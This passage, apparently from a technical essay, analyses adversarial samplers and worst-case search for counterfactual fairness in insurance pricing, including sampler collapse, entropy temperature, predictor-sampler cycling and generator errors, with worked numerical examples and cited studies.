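| 0.5 | 2% | +0.077 |
| 1 | 15% | +0.036 |
| 2 | 30% | −0.040 |

At σ = 2, only a minority of draws fall below 75, but their gaps are so much larger that they determine which way the sampler moves. At σ = 1, the sampler first moves the wrong way, but it also widens, and after roughly ten steps of size 1 it is wide enough to reverse direction. At σ = 0.5, it approaches the old end before it can widen. Starting with a nearly uniform sampler is therefore a sensible precaution, and it takes no extra work.

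One way to detect the problem with little computation is to draw ten ages uniformly at random for the same driver and compare their largest gap with the sampler's average gap. For the 75-year-old, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the ten has a gap above 0.21.

### Gradient search with only a few quantities to adjust

Grari and colleagues did not measure how often their sampler gets stuck. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) looked for small rotations and shifts that make a classifier fail. Their search adjusted three quantities, much like a search over three sensitive attributes. These were an angle of up to 30° either way, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image.

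The three searches compared were 200 gradient steps from a random start, the worst of ten random choices, and a grid of 775 combinations. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary classifiers under each search, so lower accuracy means a more successful search.

| Images | Unchanged | Gradient search | Worst of ten random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
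| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift beat 200 gradient steps on every dataset. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss against the angle and shift, they found many low local maxima, and on MNIST also large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. They suspect the local maxima are such an obstacle because there are only three quantities to adjust. Gradient search works well for changes to individual pixels, where there are thousands. A later paper, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), confirms that a grid finds the worst rotations and shifts. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

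Random choices also worked in training. On CIFAR-10, training with one random rotation and shift per image raised accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 58.9%. Drawing ten per image and training on the worst of them raised it to 69.2%, but took about six times as long as ordinary training.

Gradient search can fail even when it varies only one quantity. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. Gradient search over the camera's roll angle did no better than random search, and it did worse when it also varied image contrast. A method that repeatedly divides the range of angles found more failures than either. Part of the difficulty may be specific to this system. For example, its error jumps when it switches to a different detected object,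 and such jumps can't be predicted from the gradient.

A driver's price probably changes more smoothly with age than a classifier's loss does with rotation. With one sensitive attribute, the gap may often have just two slopes, one on each side of the real age. The image results therefore probably overstate the risk for a sampler of ages, but they show that even a small sensitive space can be hard to search with gradients.

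### What the latent code cannot tell the sampler

Grari and colleagues expect the latent code to limit the risk of suboptimal solutions. This is plausible when the worst age depends on the driver's profile, as with the reckless and the cautious 45-year-old, but the code doesn't help when the worst age depends on the driver's real age, which the code is supposed to leave out.

Suppose drivers aged 20 and 75 share a code equally often, and the score again rises by 0.02 per year. The sampler has to use the same distribution for both.

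| Comparison age | Gap, 20-year-old | Gap, 75-year-old | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.002 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 98 | 2.43 | 0.21 | 1.32 |

The best shared choice is 98, which suits only the 20-year-old. A better search would not help the 75-year-old, because 98 already maximizes the shared objective.

More generally, if the drivers with a given code have real ages with mean m and variance v, and the score has slope b, their average gap at comparison age a′ is

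$$b^2\big[(a'-m)^2+v\big].$$

This is largest at the end of the range farther from m, which is 98 whenever m is below 58. If the codes are fully independent of age, m is the same for every code, so the sampler sends everyone to the same end. With a mean age of 45, that end is 98, and every driver over 58 would get the smaller of their two end gaps.

In Grari and colleagues' plot, the sampler nevertheless drew mostly younger ages for a 75-year-old. Perhaps prices in the Motor data change so steeply at young ages that those ages are the worst comparison for nearly everyone. The codes also contained some information about age, which could have helped the sampler. Either way, the plot doesn't show that the code solves the problem.

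Giving the sampler the driver's real age along with the code solves this. The code stays independent because the encoder and generator are already fixed, and nobody uses the sampler to set prices. The network still has to learn to switch abruptly from 98 to 18 around a real age of 58. If its mean changes gradually instead, a narrow sampler will compare a 58-year-old with another 58-year-old and find a gap of zero, although comparing with an 18- or 98-year-old would give 0.64. A large σ avoids this by putting a peak at each end of the age range.

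### When the sigmoid saturates

A sampler that has moved far towards one end of the range can get stuck there. The factor s(1 − s) in its gradient falls from 0.25 in the middle of the range to 0.0025 at μ = −6, where the comparison age is 18.2, and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each further unit of μ in that direction. If training then corrects the predictor's treatment of young drivers and the largest gap moves elsewhere, the sampler barely moves. This problem shows up as a μ that keeps growing in magnitude while the drawn ages hardly change.

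Adam compensates only partly, so restricting μ to a range such as −4 to 4 is safer. This keeps the factor above 0.017 for draws at the mean. It also keeps the mean age between 19.4 and 96.6, which lowers the 75-year-old's largest possible gap at the mean age from 1.30 to 1.23.

### Restarts and uniform draws

A narrow sampler that starts at a random age has a 29% chance of starting above 75, which is the wrong side for the 75-year-old. The insurer can start three samplers independently and use the one that gives the largest gap. The chance that all three start on the wrong side is 2.4%. Restarts are much less useful against a narrow surcharge. If only 1% of starting ages lead to it, ten restarts will find it less than 10% of the time.

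Different starting points can also lead to similar answers. Dong and colleagues compared image changes found by repeated gradient searches with changes drawn from a learned distribution. The average distance between two changes was 1.56 for the searches and 1.95 for the draws.

Many image methods save time by continuing from an earlier search instead of restarting. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes methods that start each search from the change found in the previous batch or the previous pass through the data. A sampler network similarly keeps its weights from batch to batch. Carrying over earlier results saves steps, but it also preserves any mistaken direction.

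Another precaution is to replace some of the learned draws, say 20%, with uniform ones, so that every age keeps some weight in the penalty. However, uniform draws don't depend on φ, so under the usual update they can correct the predictor but not move the sampler. With the learned part stuck at 98, the 75-year-old's expected gap rises only from 0.21 to 0.24.

### Why the sampler collapses

Even when a sampler finds the largest gap, the objective still rewards narrowing, because the expected gap is an average and moving probability from any other age to the worst one raises it. As Dong and colleagues point out, the best unrestricted distribution therefore puts all its probability on a single point.

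Suppose the gap peaks inside the range and near the peak equals g₀ − c(z − z₀)²/2, where z is the value before squashing and c measures how sharply the gap falls away. A sampler centred on the peak has an expected gap of g₀ − cσ²/2. The derivative with respect to σ is −cσ, so every gradient step shrinks σ by the same proportion. The signs are a steadily falling σ and almost identical draws for the same driver.

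A collapsed sampler does little harm while the age with the largest gap stays the same. But training pushes the predictor to remove that gap, and the sampler gets no information about where the next largest one is.

Dong and colleagues prevent collapse by rewarding *entropy*, H(p) = −E[log p], which is highest for the uniform distribution. The sampler then maximises the expected gap plus τH(p), where the *temperature* τ sets the importance of spread. For the squashed normal distribution, apart from a constant,

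$$H=\log\sigma+\mathbb{E}\big[\log s(1-s)\big].$$

The first term has derivative 1/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. If we ignore the second term, the width at an interior peak settles where τ/σ = cσ, or σ = √(τ/c). The second term's derivative with respect to μ is the average of 1 − 2s, which approaches ±1 near either end and points towards the middle. The entropy reward therefore helps with saturation as well as collapse, because it still pulls on μ with a strength of about τ where the gap's gradient has almost vanished.

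In their image experiments, Dong and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1. More entropy generally made the classifier more robust, but too high a temperature reduced robustness. They used 0.01 for their main results.

### What the temperature does

One can work out the best distribution for a given temperature. The sampler maximises

$$\int p(a')\,\text{gap}(a')\,da'-\tau\int p(a')\log p(a')\,da'$$

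subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a′) to zero gives gap(a′) − τ(log p(a′) + 1) − κ = 0, where κ is the multiplier for the constraint. Therefore

$$p(a')=\frac{\exp(\text{gap}(a')/\tau)}{\int \exp(\text{gap}(t)/\tau)\,dt}.$$

Suppose the gap is 1 on 1% of the sensitive values and 0 elsewhere. With τ = 0.2, that 1% gets a relative weight of e⁵, or about 148, and receives 60% of the draws. The last column shows the result after training has reduced the gap to 0.25.

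| Temperature τ | Draws in the 1%, gap of 1 | Draws in the 1%, gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 11% |

With a fixed temperature, the sampler drifts back towards the uniform distribution as training shrinks the gaps. For the same reason, one can't copy a temperature from another problem. In the Motor data, the mean gap after training was about 0.0005. At τ = 0.01, an age with ten times that gap would be only 1.6 times as likely as an age with no gap. Setting τ to a fraction of the largest gap in recent draws would avoid this.

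### Fitting the sampler to weighted draws

The ideal density can have several peaks, which a squashed normal often cannot match. Maximising the gap plus entropy is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the sampler's distribution q to the ideal one p, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q/p)]. This divergence heavily penalises draws where p is small, so a narrow sampler tends to cover one peak and miss the rest.

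*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) minimises KL(p‖q) instead, which penalises a sampler for missing a peak. The paper trains text classifiers against a second network that represents the worst distribution of texts. Applied to ages, the method would draw ages uniformly, weight each by exp(gap/τ), and adjust the sampler to make the heavily weighted ages more likely. Because the draws are uniform, they could move the sampler towards ages with large gaps, even ones it rarely draws. The update doesn't need the slope of the gap, so it would work with decision trees.

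The fit can still be poor. If a driver has equally large gaps at 35 and 60, a squashed normal fitted to both is centred on about 46. Very rare gaps also remain hard to find, because a gap can't get a high weight until a uniform draw lands on it.

Michel and colleagues tested the change on a small problem with two clusters of points that need different classification rules. One cluster was 50 times larger than the other. The adversary was a normal distribution with a movable centre and a fixed width, similar to the learned sampler without its squashing. The table shows means and standard deviations over ten runs.

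| Adversary | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worse cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 ± 0.1% | 49.8 ± 0.1% |
| Unrestricted | 50.0 ± 0.1% | 49.9 ± 0.1% |
| Approximate limit on the KL divergence | 76.6 ± 9.9% | 58.4 ± 9.3% |
| Reversed KL divergence | 77.0 ± 0.4% | 64.3 ± 1.3% |

The unrestricted adversary diverged every time, leaving a classifier no better than chance. Limiting the statistical divergence helped on average, but results varied widely between runs. Reversing the direction of that divergence made training much more stable. A sampler of ages can't diverge in quite the way the unrestricted adversary did, because the sigmoid keeps its draws in range, but it can saturate.

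### Reweighting people instead of ages

A divergence penalty can also keep a sampler close to a chosen reference distribution p₀. The best density is then proportional to p₀(a′) × exp(gap(a′)/τ). If p₀ is uniform, this is the same as the entropy result. *On the Fairness Road* (Grari, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) uses such a penalty in its method, ROAD, to reweight real people.

ROAD addresses group fairness, with a binary sensitive attribute and no counterfactual individuals. An opponent tries to infer each person's sensitive attribute from the prediction, and a weighting network gives more weight to people for whom the opponent succeeds. This is meant to reduce differences between the sensitive groups within subgroups not listed in advance, such as women in their thirties. If Lᵢ is the opponent's loss for person i, the ideal weight is proportional to exp(−Lᵢ/τ).

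When the temperature τ was low on COMPAS, a dataset of about 7,000 people with criminal convictions, most weights were close to 0 and a few were very high. At τ = 0, the worst subgroup difference fell to exactly zero because the predictor was giving everyone the same output. The weights had concentrated on one training record after another until no differences remained. An insurer who sees this difference disappear should check whether prices still vary between drivers.

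The weights were more reliable when a neural network produced them and when they had to average 1 within each sensitive group. Weights from a network often worked better than the ideal formula, apparently because a network gives similar people similar weights. On law-school data, a linear network did better than networks with one or three hidden layers. When the weights only had to average 1 overall, members of the larger group got higher weights than everyone in the smaller group and received most of the correction.

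On three datasets, ROAD mostly gave the best accuracy for a given worst subgroup difference. On the law-school data, it matched the accuracy of an ordinary group-fair model (0.60, against 0.72 for an unconstrained one) and had a smaller worst difference under nearly all of 12 ways of defining the subgroups. These comparisons keep the best results from a sweep of settings, which may have favoured ROAD because it was run with 200 combinations, while some rivals had only one setting to vary. On COMPAS, subgroups with larger differences also got higher average weights, which is broader evidence that the weights are well placed than a plot for one 75-year-old.

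Weights of this kind could also protect the one driver in a thousand with a gap of 4,900 squared euros, who has little effect on the learned sampler's average over drivers. With weights proportional to exp(gap/τ) and τ = 700, that driver gets 52% of the total weight.

### When the predictor and sampler go in circles

Suppose a price model is too inflexible to remove two surcharges at once. It charges a 45-year-old €(35 + t) more if their age is changed to 20 and €(35 − t) more if it is changed to 90, and training can change only t. The best compromise is t = 0, where the worst squared gap is 35², or 1,225 squared euros.

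If the sampler always draws age 20, training lowers t to −35. The gap at 20 disappears, but the surcharge at 90 is now €70. The sampler then moves to 90, training raises t to 35, and the €70 surcharge returns to age 20. The worst gap is 4,900 after every correction, four times as large as necessary. On a training curve, the gap at the sampled age falls to zero, jumps when the sampler moves, and falls again.

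The compromise is stable only if the sampler draws each age half the time. In this example, a spread-out sampler is therefore part of the solution. With an entropy reward, the probability of drawing 20 becomes 1/(1 + exp(−140t/τ)), because the two gaps differ by 140t. If the sampler and the predictor each respond fully in turn, t changes to

$$t_{\text{new}}=-35\tanh(70t/\tau).$$

The swings die out only if τ is at least 2,450 squared euros. At τ = 4,900, t at least halves in every round. At τ = 1,225, t ends up alternating between about −33.5 and 33.5, which is hardly better than with no entropy.

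Small enough steps also lead to the compromise here, even without entropy, because the expected gap contains a t² term that damps the swings. There is no such term in a game where one side changes x to lower xy and the other changes y to raise it. The solution of that game is x = y = 0. When both sides move simultaneously with step size η, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step. When they take turns, as Grari and colleagues' predictor and sampler do, and the steps are small, they circle the solution without approaching it.

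Michel and colleagues note that gradient training is not generally guaranteed to reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of settings that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. They add that an equilibrium may not exist for objectives like those of neural networks. They are encouraged, however, by the successful training of image generators in the same adversarial way.

### Why one sampler step is only an approximation

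According to Dong and colleagues' version of Danskin's theorem, the predictor's update can treat the sampler as fixed only when the sampler has reached a single best distribution. One sampler step rarely achieves this, and the condition also fails when two distributions tie for best.

Ties are likely late in training, because the predictor lowers the largest gap until it meets the next largest. At t = 0, the gaps at ages 20 and 90 are equal, with slopes of +70 and −70. By Danskin's theorem, the worst gap changes in each direction at the larger of the two gaps' rates, so it rises at a rate of 70 whichever way t moves. A predictor that follows the gradient from age 20 alone will lower t and move away from the best compromise.

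Dong and colleagues' proof also assumes bounded densities, which excludes a sampler whose σ can shrink to zero. A lower limit on σ therefore has a theoretical justification as well as a practical one.

ROAD updates its opponent and its weighting network several times before each predictor update, and Grari, Laugel and colleagues report that this makes training far more stable. If the search is too weak, the predictor can appear fair without being fair. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, an image classifier trained against a one-step search classified 79.9% of images correctly under a similar one-step search, but only 0.1% under a 20-step search.

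Extra sampler steps alone don't stop the circling, because the sampler in the price example already responds fully. The predictor also has to move slowly. With a predictor step size of 0.01 and a sampler that always finds the larger gap, t moves by about 0.7 per step near the compromise, so t stays within about €1 of the compromise.

### Averaging, and choosing which predictor to keep

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce such swings by averaging. They optimise decisions, such as how much stock to order, against a network that generates unfavourable scenarios. Before each change to the decision, they update the network many times and average the decision's gradients over those updates. They also return the average of all the decisions rather than the last one. In the price example, averaging t = −35 and t = 35 gives t = 0, which is exactly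 the compromise.

The error from stopping early provably falls in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, if each round has enough inner updates. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the decision and a search that always finds the true maximum, and the bound still contains a term that more rounds do not remove. A neural price model isn't convex in its parameters, and its sampler can miss the maximum. In 200 robot-navigation tasks with a non-convex objective, which the proof doesn't cover, the method still reduced collisions with pedestrians from 22 to 11, but the number of times the robot reached its goal fell from 200 to 195.

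An insurer can average the prices from several saved models rather than their parameters, since averaging the parameters of neural networks can give a poor network. For any driver and comparison age, the squared gap of the average price is never larger than the average of the models' squared gaps. In the price example, the average price has a squared gap of 1,225 at both ages, while the two separate models' squared gaps average 2,450.

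If the insurer wants to keep a single model, the last one and the one with the lowest recent training gap may both be bad choices. At t = −35, the model looks perfect on the training gap because the sampler is still drawing age 20. Michel and colleagues save the adversary at regular intervals, test each saved model against all the saved adversaries, and keep the model whose worst result is best.

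They tried this on film reviews in which 95% of the negative sentences, but only 5% of the positive ones, began with the word "so". Choosing the model with the best average accuracy gave 0% accuracy on the worst of the four groups. Choosing by testing against the saved adversaries raised this to 25%, or 31% after they excluded adversaries that had moved too far from the data. Choosing with knowledge of the groups gave 51%. For the insurer, testing against samplers saved at both ages would expose the €70 surcharge in either extreme model and favour a model near t = 0. But if every saved sampler had settled at 98 for the 75-year-old, this test too would miss the gap at 18.

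## Worst cases that are errors of the generator

A sampler that finds the largest measured gap may have found a mistake in the generator instead of unfairness in the price model. Write d for the price difference between the real driver and the correct counterfactual, and e for the extra difference that comes from generating the wrong car or mileage. The measured gap is

$$(d+e)^2=d^2+2de+e^2.$$

Training moves the sampler towards ages with a large e as readily as towards ages with a large d.

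Suppose a price model is perfectly fair, but generator errors shift the price by a random amount at each of 50 ages, with a standard deviation of €10. A uniform sampler measures a mean gap of about 100 squared euros. The largest of the 50 errors is typically about €25, so a sampler that finds the maximum measures a gap of about 625 squared euros, entirely due to generator error. Real errors are similar at neighbouring ages, so there are fewer independent chances for an extreme one.

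But in practice the generator's errors also tend to be largest where data are scarce, and the search often ends up there anyway. In Grari and colleagues' synthetic insurance data, the ages of the 4,000 training customers range from about 27 to 63, if the stated spread is a standard deviation. Fewer than 5% are under 35 or over 55. The largest gaps are at the ends of the range, where the generator had almost no training data. Also regenerating the driver at the real age does not cancel an error that appears only at 63.

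### A driver with a negative mileage

Suppose a price model charges €380 plus one cent per kilometre, plus a surcharge that falls from €120 at age 20 to zero at 30. A 45-year-old who drives 12,000 km a year pays €500. In the insurer's data, the mileage of such drivers is constant up to age 45, then falls by 300 km per year of age to 3,000 km at 75. The data include hardly any drivers over 80. The correct mileage levels off at 3,000 km, but the generator continues the straight line and gives the 95-year-old version of this driver −3,000 km a year.

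| Age given to the driver | Generated mileage (km) | Correct mileage (km) | Price, generated | Price, correct | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12,000 | 12,000 | €620 | €620 | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| 75 | 3,000 | 3,000 | €410 | €410 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 95 | −3,000 | 3,000 | €350 | €410 | 22,500 | 8,100 |

At age 95, d is −€90 and e is −€60. The measured gap of 22,500 is the sum of the true gap of 8,100, 3,600 from the error alone, and 10,800 from the product term 2de. An error increases the measured gap much more when it has the same sign as the real difference. A sampler that finds the maximum will draw age 95, although the worst true gap is at age 20. Every age over 85 has a larger measured gap than age 20, and those are exactly the ages with a negative mileage.

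Errors can also hide unfairness. If the generator left the mileage at 12,000 km, the 95-year-old version would pay €500 and the measured gap would be zero. Because the sampler searches for large gaps, its list of worst cases will include errors that exaggerate unfairness but miss those that hide it.

### What the false gap costs

Training can shrink the gap at age 95 by lowering the price per kilometre. Suppose the most accurate price is one cent and mileage has a standard deviation of 4,000 km among real drivers. For simplicity, this example uses this driver's gap as the penalty for everyone, with λ = 0.1 and a sampler that stays at 95. The best price is then 0.42 cents per kilometre, which adds 546 squared euros of prediction error. If the generator had produced the correct mileage, the best price would be 0.66 cents and the added error 181 squared euros. A real driver who covers 4,000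 km less than average used to save €40 and now saves €17. The €120 surcharge at age 20 doesn't change, because the sampler never draws that age.

A sampler that can move freely would do less harm. It would switch to age 20 once the price per kilometre fell below 0.8 cents. But as training reduced the surcharge, the impossible 95-year-old would become the worst case again, and the predictor would lose more accuracy.

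Random errors may be less harmful. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests a fairness method that outputs a set of possible answers instead of one, adding increasing amounts of random noise when generating the counterfactuals. The method still reduced unfairness and was about as robust to the noise as other counterfactually fair methods. This is reassuring for a uniform sampler, but random noise does not imitate a learned sampler's search for the errors that raise the gap most.

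### Rare drivers and impossible ones

Restricting the sampler to ages with plenty of data, for example up to 80, removes the negative mileages, but it also excludes real 95-year-olds, whom uniform sampling was meant to protect. The training data contains so few 95-year-olds that most of their protection comes from comparing other people with counterfactual versions of themselves at 95. With a cut-off at 80, training could leave a €300 surcharge for drivers over 90 almost unchanged.

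It seems better to keep every age and reject generated people who are impossible at that age, such as a 95-year-old who drives −3,000 km. A 95-year-old who drives 3,000 km is rare but possible. This doesn't settle every case, because with only three real 95-year-olds in the data, nobody can tell whether 500 km or 6,000 km would be typical. The insurer should then report the gap as unresolved and look for more records of old drivers, rather than call the price model fair or unfair at that age.

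### How wrong causal assumptions change the result

A generator can also be wrong at ordinary ages if its causal graph is wrong. In the master's thesis *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, Ball (2018) simulated data from known equations, inferred latent codes using incorrect graphs, and trained predictors on those codes. The unfairness score was the total change in predictions when the sensitive attribute flips, divided by the total change in true outcomes. A score of 0 means predictions don't change, and a score near 1 means they change about as much as the true outcomes do.

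- Leaving out an arrow from the sensitive attribute to a feature made predictions less fair, and the harm generally grew with the strength of the missing effect. The code then contains a trace of the attribute.
- Leaving out an arrow between two features had little effect.
- Adding unnecessary arrows did little harm with a few variables. Beyond about five, small estimation errors accumulated and unfairness became significant.
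- A hidden variable that influenced both the features and the outcome made predictions unfair only if it depended on the sensitive attribute. Otherwise it reduced accuracy but not fairness.

An insurer who is unsure whether age affects mileage should therefore usually include the arrow, since the estimated effect can still be close to zero. If the graph has many features, though, including many doubtful arrows is also risky.

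In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) examine hidden influences more systematically. They represent such an influence as a correlation between the unexplained parts of two features. They first train a predictor that is counterfactually fair if this correlation is zero, then generate counterfactuals from a model with a correlation of p and measure the predictor's average squared gap.

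On the law-school data, the gap rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and numerical instability the last, so the slow growth in between is probably the most informative. They also used a survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from three satisfaction scores, with race as the sensitive attribute. They had three correlations to choose, so they used gradient ascent to find the combination within a set limit that gave the largest gap. The gap followed a similar pattern to the one in the law-school data.

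On both datasets, the gap stayed below the scores of two ordinary predictors. The comparison is uneven, though, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions changed with race.

The slow growth also fits Ball's finding about hidden variables that do not depend on the sensitive attribute. If all the links are linear, such a variable can mislead the modeller about how much of race's effect on exam scores passes through earlier grades, but it doesn't change the total effect. The unexplained part of each student's score therefore stays the same when race changes, and the predictor remains fair. Kilbertus and colleagues allow nonlinear links, where the errors may not cancel.

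The method is most useful when an auditor starts with a gap that would be unacceptable, finds the smallest correlation that produces it, and asks experts whether a hidden influence that strong is plausible.

A small generator error can also produce a large gap when the predictor reacts sharply to small changes in its inputs. In one of Valério and colleagues' simulations, the permitted causal models agreed closely, but a random forest's score for the same person still varied by about 0.14 between them on a scale from 0 to 1. A logistic regression's score varied by about 0.02.

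Some audits rely on untested causal assumptions. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, used an algorithm to infer causal graphs for two sources of student data and deleted links with weights below 0.1. They then built predictors only from features that the sensitive attribute does not influence in the inferred graph. If the algorithm misses a link from disability to a feature, or the threshold deletes it, the predictor can use that feature even though disability influences it. One link below the threshold probably does little damage, but several could add up.

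### Four checks on the worst cases

**Regenerating people at their own value** tests the generator for errors. If a 45-year-old who pays €500 comes out at age 45 with a price of €540, a €40 difference at another age is not evidence of unfairness. The insurer should improve the generator before interpreting any worst cases. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) repeats this regeneration several times to expose distortions. It also changes a value and then changes it back, which should return the original if the features determine the code exactly.

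A generator must pass these tests, but passing them is weak evidence that its counterfactuals are right. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returns the original gets a perfect score on both. Monteiro and colleagues have a third test that can catch this failure, in which a separate model estimates the changed attribute from the generated features. If people whose age was supposedly changed from 45 to 95 still look 45 to that model, the measured gaps are probably too small and the generator needs retraining.

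The straight-line mileage generator also passes the first two tests, since 12,000 km at 45 becomes −3,000 km at 95 and returns to 12,000 km back at 45. It would also pass a stricter test from *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), which checks whether the result depends on the path. Going from 45 to 70 and then to 95 gives the same −3,000 km as going directly from 45 to 95.

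The insurer should measure how well the data support the chosen counterfactuals, which should catch the negative mileage. Two measures come from research on counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to a person's features that would reverse a decision. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) trains a network to restore damaged records and treats a large restoration error as a sign of an unrealistic person. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses the average distance to real people in the target class. The insurer should compare generated 95-year-olds with the oldest real drivers, because even a realistic 95-year-old is far from the average customer.

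Known rules help identify the generator's errors where there are few real people to compare with. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a score for the share of counterfactuals that violate known causal dependencies. An insurer could similarly count generated drivers with negative mileages or more years of driving than their age allows.

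If a worst case is impossible, the insurer should correct the generator and repeat the search. Setting negative mileages to zero isn't enough, because the measured difference at 95 would still be €120 instead of €90. If the case is possible but rare, it should stay on the list with a warning. If similar real people are common, the case can go on to the next check.

**An auditor can repeat the measurement with a second generator.** Generators that fit the data equally well can give different counterfactuals, as with the 315- and 295-horsepower cars. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) proposes estimating the largest error this ambiguity could cause. In its tests, the estimate was negligible for a model whose counterfactuals are determined by the data, and larger for one whose counterfactuals are not. An auditor can also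 use a generator that estimates its own uncertainty, such as *CAFE* (2026), which produces a distribution of counterfactual outcomes for each person and so shows whose results are least certain.

Suppose a second generator agrees with the first up to age 75 but gives the 95-year-old 1,000 km. The gap at age 95 is then 12,100 instead of 22,500, while both generators give a gap of 14,400 at age 20. The insurer should correct the surcharge at 20 first and treat the size of the gap at 95 as uncertain. In training, the sampler could maximise the smaller of the two gaps at each age, so that an error made by only one generator cannot inflate the gap. Ma and colleagues instead use the least favourable generator, which is less likely to miss real unfairness but more likely to sacrifice accuracy to correct unfairness that doesn't exist.

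Two generators that use the same causal graph can agree even if the graph is wrong. If the result depends on a doubtful arrow, one of the generators should use a graph without that arrow.

**A domain expert should read the ten worst cases.** The cases should come from clearly different drivers and ages, since a collapsed sampler may otherwise produce the same mistake ten times. The expert needs to see the real driver, the generated version and both prices. A similar real person of the generated age is useful for comparison. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) audits credit decisions using matched people from another group instead of generated ones, without claiming that they are causal counterfactuals. A match can show that such a person exists, but not that the 45-year-old would have become that person.

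If the expert finds the same fault in several cases, such as old drivers with the mileage of commuters, the insurer should fix that part of the generator and run all four checks again. If a case is believable and the price difference has no acceptable reason, the insurer should correct the price model. If the expert cannot tell, the insurer should leave the case unresolved and not use it to justify a less accurate price for real drivers.

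## Searching for the worst gap directly, in training and in audits

For one driver and one price model, the gap depends only on a few sensitive values, and an insurer can search for the largest gap without training a sampler. The amount of computation depends on how many counterfactual drivers the insurer has to generate and price.

### Grids, random draws and gradient ascent

A grid tests every combination of evenly spaced values. With ten values per attribute, it needs 10 evaluations for one attribute, 1,000 for three and 100,000 for five. Such a grid always hits a box-shaped region that covers at least a tenth of each attribute's range. With three attributes, the smallest such region fills 0.1% of the sensitive space, and 1,000 uniform draws would have only a 63% chance of hitting it.

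Thin slices are harder for a grid to find. If a surcharge applies to 1% of the age range, whatever the other two attributes are, the region is ten times larger, but the grid tests only ten different ages and so has about a 10% chance of finding the surcharge. With 1,000 random draws, about ten would land on it.

A grid also gives a guarantee if the insurer knows how much the price can change from one value to the next. Suppose there are three attributes with 50 values each, and one step in any attribute changes the price by at most €10. If the insurer tests the middle value of every group of five in each attribute, every combination is at most six steps from a tested one, so the largest price difference can exceed the largest one found by at most €60. Testing the middle value of every group of three lowers this limit to €30 but takes 4,913 evaluations.

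The chance that at least one of k random draws hits a region is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the region's share of the space.

| Share of the space | 100 draws | 300 draws | 3,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

Random search needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of hitting a region that a single draw hits with probability p. In training, the insurer can draw k ages for each driver and penalise only the largest gap. For the 75-year-old in the worked example, the largest gap in ten draws averages 1.01, compared with 0.33 for a single draw and a true maximum of 1.30. For a €70 surcharge in 0.1% of the space, using the worst of ten draws raises the average penalty from 4.9λ to about 49λ, while a learned sampler that finds the surcharge can raise it to 4,900λ.

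For each person, gradient ascent changes the sensitive values step by step in the direction that raises the gap. Its success depends on how many starting points lead to the peak, not on how wide the peak is. If the peak covers 0.01% of the space but the gap slopes up towards it from 20% of the space, ten random starts have an 89% chance of reaching it. With 20 steps per start, and each step taking about as much compute as three evaluations, the search uses as much compute as 600 random draws, which would have a 6% chance of hitting the peak. If the gap is flat around the peak, there is no slope to follow. Gradient searches over a few quantities often get stuck, so it is sensible to make a few hundred random draws and then climb from the best five.

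### When a learned sampler is cheaper

A learned sampler spreads the computation needed for the search over many drivers and training steps. With 4,000 drivers and 100 epochs, a sampler that generates one counterfactual driver per driver per epoch generates 400,000 in total. Taking the worst of ten draws requires 4 million, and a grid of 1,000 combinations requires 400 million. Each of the sampler's draws takes more computation because the gradient has to pass back through the generator, but the total is still far below that of the grid.

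The saving is worthwhile if there are several sensitive attributes, the generator is slow, and drivers with similar codes have their largest gaps in similar places. With one attribute, taking the worst of ten draws is simpler and probably good enough.

An audit differs from training because the predictor is finished and the search happens only once. The 400,000 evaluations that would train a sampler are enough to give each of 1,000 test customers 400 uniform draws instead. For each customer, the chance that at least one draw lands in any given region covering 1% of the space would be 98%. A direct search is therefore the better choice unless the insurer audits a very large number of people.

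### Searching around each person during training

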